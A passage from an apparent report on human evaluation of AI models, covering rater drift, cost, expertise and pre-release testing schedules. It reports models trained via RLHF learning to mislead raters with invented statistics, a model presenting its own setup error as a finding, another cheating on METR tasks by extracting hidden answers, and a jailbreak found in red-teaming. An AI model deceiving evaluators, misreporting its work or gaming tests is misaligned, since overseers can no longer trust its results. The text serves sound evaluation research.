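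That is mildly reassuring, but about five hours of reading over a week is a light load. Quality can also change while the pace stays steady, as the Setswana project shows. The readers agreed on only 53.8% of choices between two stories, barely more than chance, so a decline in agreement would have been hard to see.

Hidden repeats provide a more direct test. The evaluator shows a rater some items twice without saying so, and compares the two scores:

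drift = average of (second score − first score)

Ordinary inconsistency makes some second scores higher and others lower, so it mostly cancels out in this average, but drift does not. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one person rated model outputs on nine numerical scales, with eight hidden repeats among 168 items. On the repeats, the person gave the same score 54.2% of the time and came within one point 86.1% of the time. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were more consistent when they used a five-point scale to judge how similar two model responses were. All their repeat scores were within a point of the originals, even though the two responses had swapped places. Neither result shows whether the differences were mostly in one direction, so they measure consistency, not drift.

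Tim Schipper looked for drift in his own scoring while judging eight research reports at an AI safety event. In *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), he reports that his average clarity score rose from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four. With so few reports and such varied scores, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, or because the later reports were clearer. But when he reread the first four, he decided he had been too harsh on two of them. Rereading half the reports is a time-consuming check, since each was supposed to take 20 to 30 minutes.

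### When random order helps

Evaluators can often tolerate drift in raters' standards if they mix the models' outputs in random order. Suppose model A deserves an average score of 70 and model B deserves 68, and raters become one point more generous per hour during a three-hour session. Random ordering raises both scores by the same amount on average, so the expected gap remains two points.

| Schedule | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
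| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drift | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Random order | 71.5 | 69.5 | 2 |
| All of A, then all of B | 70.75 | 70.25 | 0.5 |
| All of B, then all of A | 72.25 | 68.75 | 3.5 |

Random order gives the correct lead because the raters' growing generosity raises both models' scores equally. But both scores are 1.5 points too high, so a developer who requires a score of 71 before release would wrongly approve model A. Pairwise comparisons similarly keep the lead accurate, since the rater judges both answers in the same mood.

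Ratings drifted in this way in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), in which two researchers judged whether uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers annoyed them. One was annoyed by 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers in the main set and by 17.9% in a set labelled later. The other's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Some of this may be chance, but in both sets, both researchers found the phrase more annoying in 2026 papers than in 2019 papers. The comparison between years therefore held, although neither researcher's ratings gave a stable estimate of how often the phrase annoys people.

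Showing answers in random order doesn't help if tiredness changes the models' ratings by different amounts. Suppose A makes a factual error in 5% of its answers and B in 20%. Fresh raters who catch 80% of errors will report rates of 4% and 16%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If tired raters catch only 40%, they will report 2% and 8%, and the gap halves. In pairwise comparisons, if raters stop reading and make a fifth of their choices at random, a true win rate of 55% appears as 54%, and detecting the difference between the models takes about 1,225 comparisons instead of 784.

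Changes in raters' standards are most serious when raters judge an old model in one month and its successor in another. Suppose the old model scored 70 in March. The new one deserves 73, but by May the raters have become four points stricter, so it scores 69. The developer wrongly concludes that the new model is worse, and collecting more judgements in May would make that conclusion look more certain. Even a single evaluation can take long enough for standards to change. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes software for human evaluation, notes that the human ratings for the 2025 WMT translation competition took two months.

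The developer can fix this by mixing some of the old model's answers with the new ones. If the old answers now average 66, the new model is three points ahead. But the old answers need about as many fresh judgements as the new ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a three-point lead with 80% power takes about 700 answers from each model, or fewer if both answer the same prompts. Drift can therefore roughly double the cost of evaluating each new version, because the developer can't reuse the March scores.

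### Raters who use language models

Some raters save effort by asking a language model to do the task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used one to summarise text, based on their keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* put the share at around 30% for a summarising task with no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and blocking copy and paste reduced the share by about half.

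In newer surveys with 250 participants, the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Preventive measures reduced the use of language models but did not always improve the data. None of the participants used an AI agent that operates the browser by itself. Such agents are now much more capable, and blocking copy and paste would do little to stop them.

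All these figures come from writing tasks. Choosing the better of two short answers takes so little effort that cheating may not be worthwhile, but comparing two long reports takes enough effort that it could be. Cheating would also be harder to catch, because a click leaves no text for a detector to examine.

Raters who cheat by using a language model can do more damage than their share of the group would imply, because those who use the same model repeat its mistakes. Suppose three raters judge each item, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong 10.4% of the time. If two of them instead copy the same language model, which is also wrong 20% of the time, they always outvote the third, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The two copied verdicts always match, so inter-rater agreement rises as the evaluation gets worse, and an evaluator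 who monitors only agreement would see an improvement. The study would also no longer measure what people think, which is usually the reason for paying them.

### Working conditions

Unlike most of the raters above, many people who judge model outputs for a living work for outside contractors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises press reports and research on this industry, listing high daily volumes, low pay, insecure contracts, repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, little mental-health support, and pressure to continue while distressed. Most of this evidence concerns people who moderate content or label harmful text. Much less is public about people who compare chatbot answers, though some may do both jobs, and prompts about abuse or self-harm can also be distressing.

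The two researchers suggest that strain could change what raters prefer. For example, a distressed person may favour replies that offer immediate emotional support. If a share f of judgements comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the warmer reply by δ, the warmer model's win rate rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the win rate shifts by three points. In a study of about 2,200 comparisons, a shift of that size would usually give the warmer of two equally good models a statistically significant lead. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

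These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis to test. Outsiders can rarely test it, because published preference data seldom includes information on breaks, time on task or what a rater saw earlier in the day. Companies that employ raters could check their own records. There are also ethical reasons to limit raters' exposure, as Watts and colleagues did, even if that means giving up human judgements of safety.

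### What the remedies cost

The usual advice is to take breaks. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that its raters, who needed two to five minutes per item, received exactly that advice. But advice costs a rater money if the project pays by the item, and Hata and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people misjudge how much rest they need. None of the studies above randomly assigned raters to different breaks or session lengths, so the benefits are uncertain. The costs are easier to estimate. Take the earlier example of 3,000 judgements at five minutes each, which needs 250 hours of work at $50 an hour:

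| Remedy | Assumption | Extra paid hours | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks | Ten paid minutes in every hour | 50 | $2,500 |
| Shorter sessions | One hour instead of four, with ten minutes to settle in each time | 31 | $1,600 |
| Hidden repeats | 8% more judgements | 20 | $1,000 |

Together they add about 40% to the raters' hours. With a fixed budget, the project would get about 2,100 usable judgements instead of 3,000, so the smallest difference it can reliably detect would be almost a fifth larger.

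If scores rise by 1.09 points an hour, as they did at Bing, cutting sessions from four hours to one reduces the average inflation from 2.2 points to 0.5. That may be worth paying for if a developer needs an absolute score. Shorter sessions add little when the developer is comparing two models in random order, and the money is probably better spent on more judgements, unless the work is so demanding that tired raters start missing errors.

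Hidden repeats show whether drift has happened, though they don't prevent it. Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated 40 items per rater in each of the two main batches, the source of the 8% in the table. One rater gave the same label on 76% of the repeats and the other on 84%. With only 40 repeats, the margin of error on a consistency rate of 80% is about 12 percentage points, so a small set reveals only large problems. Long outputs make repeats more expensive, and raters are more likely to remember a report than a sentence.

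Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing that a flat fee creates. The seven story readers each received a flat $100, which came to about $14 an hour for the slowest and $50 for the fastest. The fastest was a professional reader and may have been just as careful, but anyone could have earned the higher rate by skimming. However, hourly pay can reward slowness, and it did not stop scores from rising at Bing.

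Raters who spend longer on each passage can find more errors per minute. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), two groups followed the same procedure for marking translation errors. One spent a median of 34 seconds per passage and found 0.65 errors on average, while the other spent 2.46 minutes and found 3.34. The slower group found about five times as many errors per passage and, by a rough calculation, slightly more per minute. It also had to meet stricter qualification requirements, so the extra time can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

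Scheduling is cheaper than any of these. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters complete a batch within the same fixed period and that organisers watch for raters repeating the same label in longer and longer runs. Neither measure requires more judgements, but the researchers have not tested whether they work. Fixed periods also give raters less freedom to stop when they are tired, and that freedom may partly explain why the workers on Mechanical Turk remained so accurate.

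## When raters lack the expertise to judge

Breaks and better schedules only help raters who can recognise a good answer. Suppose somebody without legal training has to choose between two answers about inheritance tax. Checking them properly might take an hour with the tax code, but the job pays for five minutes. The rater will probably pick the answer that is more fluent, detailed, confident or neatly laid out.

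These cues have some value when people write the answers, since someone who knows a subject can usually explain it more clearly than someone who is guessing. They are less useful for judging answers from language models, which can write a fluent, well-organised paragraph about a rule that doesn't exist.

### Confidence, length and first impressions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much tone matters. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. They also checked a sample of 300 answers carefully themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, the share with a factual error was:

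| Style of answer | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers found them less than a third as often in the assertive answers. An evaluator who relied on the crowd workers would therefore have picked the less accurate style. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 answers covered five styles, about 60 each, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

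Workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have had time to do so thoroughly. The job paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Raters' judgment of one quality can also affect their judgment of others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. When other workers gave overall scores from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer. Workers also preferred longer answers, until the text became repetitive.

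Length had a less clear effect in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, a newer experiment by Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026). They paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one but left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could notice the mismatch.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected (95% confidence interval) | Correct answers accepted |
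| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

People accepted three quarters of the wrong short answers and a slightly smaller share of the correct ones, so their verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The apparent advantage of medium length is weakly supported, because each length had only two or three wrong answers on average, and those in the medium group may have had more obvious mistakes. The experiment gives stronger evidence that well-paid professionals readily accept a wrong conclusion when the reasoning behind it looks sensible.

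### Crowd workers and professionals choose different winners

Researchers in machine translation noticed this problem before chatbots became common. In 2018, other researchers used judgments from bilingual crowd workers to claim that a system translated Chinese news as well as people did. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that these researchers gave no details of the workers' linguistic expertise. It also cites a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did, and corrected very little.

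Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made the most detailed comparison. They took translations from the 2020 WMT competition and had crowd workers and six professional translators score them on the same scale from 0 to 6. Six other professionals marked and classified each error. For Chinese to English, the ten sets of translations included two by people. Some of the resulting ranks were:

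| Translation | Competition's crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two groups of professionals shared no members and used different methods, yet they ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The two groups of crowd workers disagreed with the professionals and with each other. The competition's ranking even correlated negatively with the one based on error marking.

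Part of that reversal may have occurred because the competition's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original. The 0–6 scale is a fairer test because crowd workers and professionals followed the same procedure, although each passage had one crowd rating and three professional ones. For English to German, the crowd workers saw much smaller differences between the translations. Their average scores for the ten sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

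### Training a model on raters' approval

Developers use raters' preferences to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train one model to predict which answers raters will approve of, then train a second to write answers that get high scores from the first. If raters approve of confidently stated mistakes, the second model can learn to make them.

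Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens by training small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs. For the passage questions, they used two predictors of human judgement, one trained on Arena votes and the other on judgements of that task. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a predictor, so they imitated raters by rewarding any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests.

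People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each passage question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program.

| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage questions, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
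| Passage questions, task judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the models were improving.

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of apparent approval, the models improved and misled people far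 less often.

The exact percentages may not apply to current models, which are much larger than the ones in this experiment. The programming reward was also a crude imitation of human judgement. The raters worked under tight time limits, but they still had more time than a volunteer or crowd worker often spends on a judgement.

### What random mistakes cost

Mistakes are expensive even when they favour neither model. Suppose model A gives the better output on a share 0.5 + δ of prompts, and a rater picks the better output with probability a. The rater votes for A after judging correctly when A is better, or after judging wrongly when B is better:

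observed win rate = (0.5 + δ) × a + (0.5 − δ) × (1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × δ

The edge therefore shrinks by a factor of 2a − 1. Since the number of judgements needed is proportional to 1/δ², it grows by 1/(2a − 1)². For a true edge of five points and 80% power, this gives:

| Rater picks the better output | Observed win rate | Growth in judgements | Judgements needed | Hours at two minutes each |
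| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of the time | 55% | 1 | 784 | 26 |
| 90% | 54% | 1.6 | 1,225 | 41 |
| 75% | 52.5% | 4 | 3,136 | 105 |
| 60% | 51% | 25 | 19,600 | 653 |

An evaluator can use the formula to decide whether experts are worth their price. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and is right 90% of the time, a crowd worker costs $15, and both take equally long. The expert costs 6.7 times as much. If the crowd worker is right 75% of the time, the evaluator needs 2.6 times as many crowd judgements, so the crowd is cheaper. At 60% accuracy, the evaluator needs 16 times as many, and the expert is cheaper. The two cost the same when the crowd worker is right about 65% of the time.

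Evaluators rarely know *a*, the probability that a rater picks the better output, but they can estimate it from inter-rater agreement. If two raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, they agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of pairs. The 71% agreement in *GDPval* would then imply that each expert picks the better output about 82% of the time. At that accuracy, an evaluation needs more than twice as many judgements as it would with raters who made no mistakes. The estimate of *a* is too high if raters make the same mistakes, as they do when they copy the same language model.

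### Why more judgements can't correct a shared mistake

Suppose model B is actually better, and careful experts would prefer A in only 45% of comparisons. Ordinary raters judge 70% of the pairs correctly. On the other 30%, they can't tell which answer is right and choose the more confident one, which is A's in three cases out of four. A's observed win rate is:

0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 75% = 54%

| Comparisons | Typical 95% confidence interval for A's win rate | What the evaluator concludes |
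| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 44% to 64% | No clear winner |
| 1,000 | 51% to 57% | A is better |
| 10,000 | 53% to 55% | A is certainly better |

The small study is inconclusive, but its confidence interval includes the true value of 45%, while the intervals from the larger studies exclude it. A confidence interval measures only how much the result would vary if the evaluator repeated the study with similar raters, and similar raters would also favour A.

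Adding raters to each item can also increase the error rate. In the worst case that Wen and colleagues measured, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong. If every answer were equally misleading and raters judged independently, the majority verdict would be wrong 70% of the time with nine raters and about 96% of the time with 101. In practice, some answers mislead more people than others, so as the panel grows, the error rate approaches the share of answers that mislead most raters.

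A check on non-expert raters helps only if it doesn't share their weaknesses. Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 language models with human raters and found that, for scores on a scale, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that this may be because models and non-experts both rely on surface features. A language model's agreement with non-experts is therefore weak evidence that the non-experts are right.

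A better check is to have experts judge a random sample of the same pairs. In the example above, the raters' win rate for A is nine points too high. If experts made no mistakes, about 145 pairs judged by both groups would be enough to detect a bias of that size with 80% power. Real experts make mistakes, so the sample would have to be larger, but still much smaller than the full set of pairs. The evaluator can also subtract the estimated bias from the raters' result, though this adds the uncertainty of the estimate to the corrected result.

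### What disagreement between experts means

Such checks are harder to interpret when experts disagree. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the strictest professional translator for Chinese to English gave 79% more error points per passage than the most lenient. This had little effect on the ranking, because each translator judged all ten systems on the same documents. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between professionals of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is better than simpler rating scales achieved.

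Physicians show a different pattern. As mentioned earlier, those who applied *HealthBench*'s criteria to model answers disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* examined 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians and estimated how much of the variation came from each source:

| Source of variation in verdicts | Share |
| --- | --- |
| How strict the physician is in general | 2.4% |
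| Which criterion the physician applies | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The researchers describe the last row as noise, but it also includes real differences in quality, since physicians often agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. We can roughly separate the two using the disagreement rate. If two raters disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within a case is half that, or about 0.11, compared with a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the total variation, and differences between answers that physicians agree on make up a little over 20%.

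Some of the disagreement could reflect legitimate differences in standards. If some physicians were generally stricter than others, the first row of the table would be larger. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians may still differ on specific questions, such as how soon to send someone to an emergency department, and the data can't rule this out.

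Unclear criteria explain little of the disagreement among physicians. Which criterion they applied accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so rewriting the rubric would probably help only a little. Criteria that called for more evaluation, rather than checking a fact or a step, caused slightly more disagreement.

Missing information matters more. In a subset of cases, other physicians had already labelled each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it involved:

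| Conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when the conversation left out something they needed to know. They did not disagree more when medical knowledge was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. The effect of missing information matters more in practice than the researchers suggest. They play it down because the labels explain only about 3% of the variation. But if supplying the missing details reduced disagreement in those cases to the level of the others, disagreement in the subset would fall from about 19% to 13%, or by almost a third. However, real patients leave out details too, so a test that supplied them would no longer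 show how a model handles an incomplete question.

The rest could be plain inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The researchers cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Those cases were especially difficult, but they show that an expert's judgment of the same case can change a lot. Including hidden repeats in the next round would help separate inconsistency from stable differences of opinion. Evaluators can average out inconsistency, but they should report a lasting split between physicians as a finding.

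### Work that only insiders can judge

Some flaws are visible only to people who do the same work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

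Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the work was usable, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

One of their examples shows why an outsider might have been more generous. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the length limit for their replies too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who had never run such an experiment could easily accept that conclusion, because the numbers were real and the explanation was plausible.

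Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the shortfall.

The test is limited as evidence about AI in general because it covers only one small organisation. Epoch also didn't ask outsiders to grade the same work, so we don't know how much they would have missed. The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do acceptably most of the time. The method is also hard to scale, because another organisation could copy it only with its own tasks, standards and staff to do the grading.

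### How to help raters who aren't experts

One remedy is to give raters sources and tools, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that this isn't enough by itself. The readers had the passage in front of them, but they had only three minutes, and the passage was about 5,000 tokens long (perhaps 3,800 words), which takes about 15 minutes to read. The students could run the programs, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with about 34 in the benchmark.

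Giving raters more time might lower the total cost of an evaluation. Allowing each rater 15 minutes would make a judgement five times as expensive, but if accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, the evaluator would need one-sixteenth as many judgements, and the total cost would fall by more than two thirds. Experts can save raters time by marking the relevant passage in advance or writing harder tests. They do this only once per prompt, and raters can reuse the material for every model. Language models can also point out possible errors to raters, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such aids haven't tested them on subtle, misleading mistakes.

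Evaluators can also split a judgement into smaller parts. Marking each error forces raters to justify a low score, which Freitag and colleagues think helps raters avoid penalising a correct but unusual translation. But professionals who gave a single score from 0 to 6 ranked systems in nearly the same order as those who marked errors, so most of the benefit seems to have come from their expertise. Error marking is also slow at scale. Matching the full ranking closely took an estimated 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At two minutes per rating, the Chinese to English evaluation would take 124 hours of a professional's time for each system.

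Splitting a judgment into separate questions helps non-experts only if they can answer those questions. The crowd workers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers rated factual accuracy separately, but this was no easier for them than rating overall quality. Anyone can check whether an answer gives a daily limit of four grams, but someone has to know first that four grams is the correct limit.

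A rubric written by experts supplies the knowledge that raters lack. Non-experts can then apply it to any number of models, at least where the criteria are specific, but many criteria aren't. Three language models classified about 70% of the requirements in *HealthBench*'s shared criteria as evaluative, though they agreed only moderately with each other. A rater without medical training would struggle with most of those requirements.

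The remedies also differ in when they use experts' time. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 prompts and every model answers each one once. An expert takes 10 minutes to judge an answer and 15 to mark its errors. For each prompt, finding sources takes an expert 10 minutes and writing a rubric takes 30. When non-experts judge the answers, experts check a tenth of their verdicts.

| Method | Expert hours before the first model | Expert hours per model | Total for five models |
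| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts judge every answer | 0 | 167 | 833 |
| Experts mark errors in every answer | 0 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Experts find sources, others judge | 167 | 17 | 250 |
| Experts write rubrics, others apply them | 500 | 17 | 583 |

These times are illustrative, but the pattern should hold more widely. Under these assumptions, rubrics save expert time only from the fourth model, and only if the prompts stay the same. Finding sources takes less time, but it suits questions whose answers somebody can look up, not most of the tasks in Epoch's test.

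Evaluators are most likely to cut the checks on a tenth of the verdicts, because these add expert hours for every new model. But in the last two methods, only these checks can reveal a flaw the experts did not foresee. For example, someone writing a rubric for Epoch's pilot experiment might not have thought to ask whether the model had wrongly reported its own length limit as a discovery.

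## Human testing in the weeks before a release

Human judgements also take calendar time, and a developer that wants them before a release has to fit them in between building the model and launching it. The time needed is:

working days = fixed days + rater hours / (raters × hours per rater per day)

The fixed days cover designing the study, recruiting and training raters, resolving disagreements and analysing the results. Hiring more raters shortens only the judging.

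In the earlier example of 3,000 comparisons at an hour each, suppose design takes 5 working days, recruitment 10, training 3, resolving disagreements 3 and analysis 4, which makes 25 fixed days. Suppose also that each rater judges for five hours a day.

| Raters | Days of judging | Total working days | Weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 20 | 45 | 9 |
| 60 | 10 | 35 | 7 |
| 120 | 5 | 30 | 6 |

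Doubling the panel from 30 to 60 raters halves the judging time but shortens the whole study by only 22%. With easier judgements that take five minutes each, 30 raters would finish judging in under two days, but the study would still take more than five weeks. These assumptions are probably optimistic, since Mei and colleagues spent three weeks on training alone, and a larger panel takes longer to recruit.

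A developer can save more time by keeping a trained panel and a ready set of prompts. If that cuts the fixed days from 25 to 5, 30 raters would finish in five weeks and 60 in three.

### How often a new model arrives

Anthropic has released a leading Claude model about every ten weeks since autumn 2025. The dates below come from Anthropic's system cards (the test reports it publishes with its models), its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

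| Model | Release | Days since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | 7 April 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

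The average gap is 68 days, and the nine-week study takes 63. If evaluators started it on release day, they would have results about five days before the next model came out, even without the delays of academic publishing. The table also leaves out Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released between June and November 2026. Including these, Anthropic released about one model a month in that period.

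To influence the release decision, the same study would have to begin nine weeks before launch, when the developer is usually still training the model.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Testers often receive an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The developer may then train the model further, change its safeguards and tools, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). Any of these changes can make a test result out of date by release day.

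Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes such a case. Experts and non-experts tested whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, while the public got the final model with safeguards. Anthropic had a good reason to remove them for testing, because refusals would have hidden some of what the model can do. But the results can't show how the released model responds to the same requests, and they depend on the earlier snapshot being representative, as Anthropic says it is. A summary a few pages earlier states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, which would mislead anyone who read only the summary.

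According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Rewriting that prompt could therefore change the results even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Other developers also give testers early versions. xAI (2026) gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals, but ran its own reported tests on the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted. Using the final checkpoint was an improvement on Grok 4 Fast, for which xAI (2025) ran every reported test on a near-final one.

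METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release. By the time Anthropic published them in November, METR had completed a broader assessment using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment instead.

A developer can change a model's safeguards too late for testers to check them again. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI says that other red-teaming confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government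 evals* (2026) objects that the public has only the company's word for this.

Access to the final checkpoint does not guarantee a clear result. METR (2026) had this access for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

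### How long testers get

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". When another reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, but did not say how long testers get.

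Outside evaluators' own reports and the developers' system cards give more precise figures:

| Model | Release | Tester | Stated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI, AISI's American counterpart | 1 week |
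| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The last two rows come from METR (2026) and METR's Opus 5.5 evaluation (2026). The rest come from miclchen, who compiled them with a language model's help and did some spot checks. Developers often don't disclose how long testers had, so the table may not be typical of the industry. It also omits testers who got no time. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI had tested Mythos 5 but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

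The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most kinds of severe risk and most evaluation methods. METR had half that time for the two Claude models. Even with a trained panel and only five days of fixed work, a ten-day window leaves five days for judging. The 3,000 hours of comparisons would then need 120 raters, whereas a 20-day window would need 40.

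Short windows also affect which tests evaluators choose. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, but the tasks were too easy to reveal one. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

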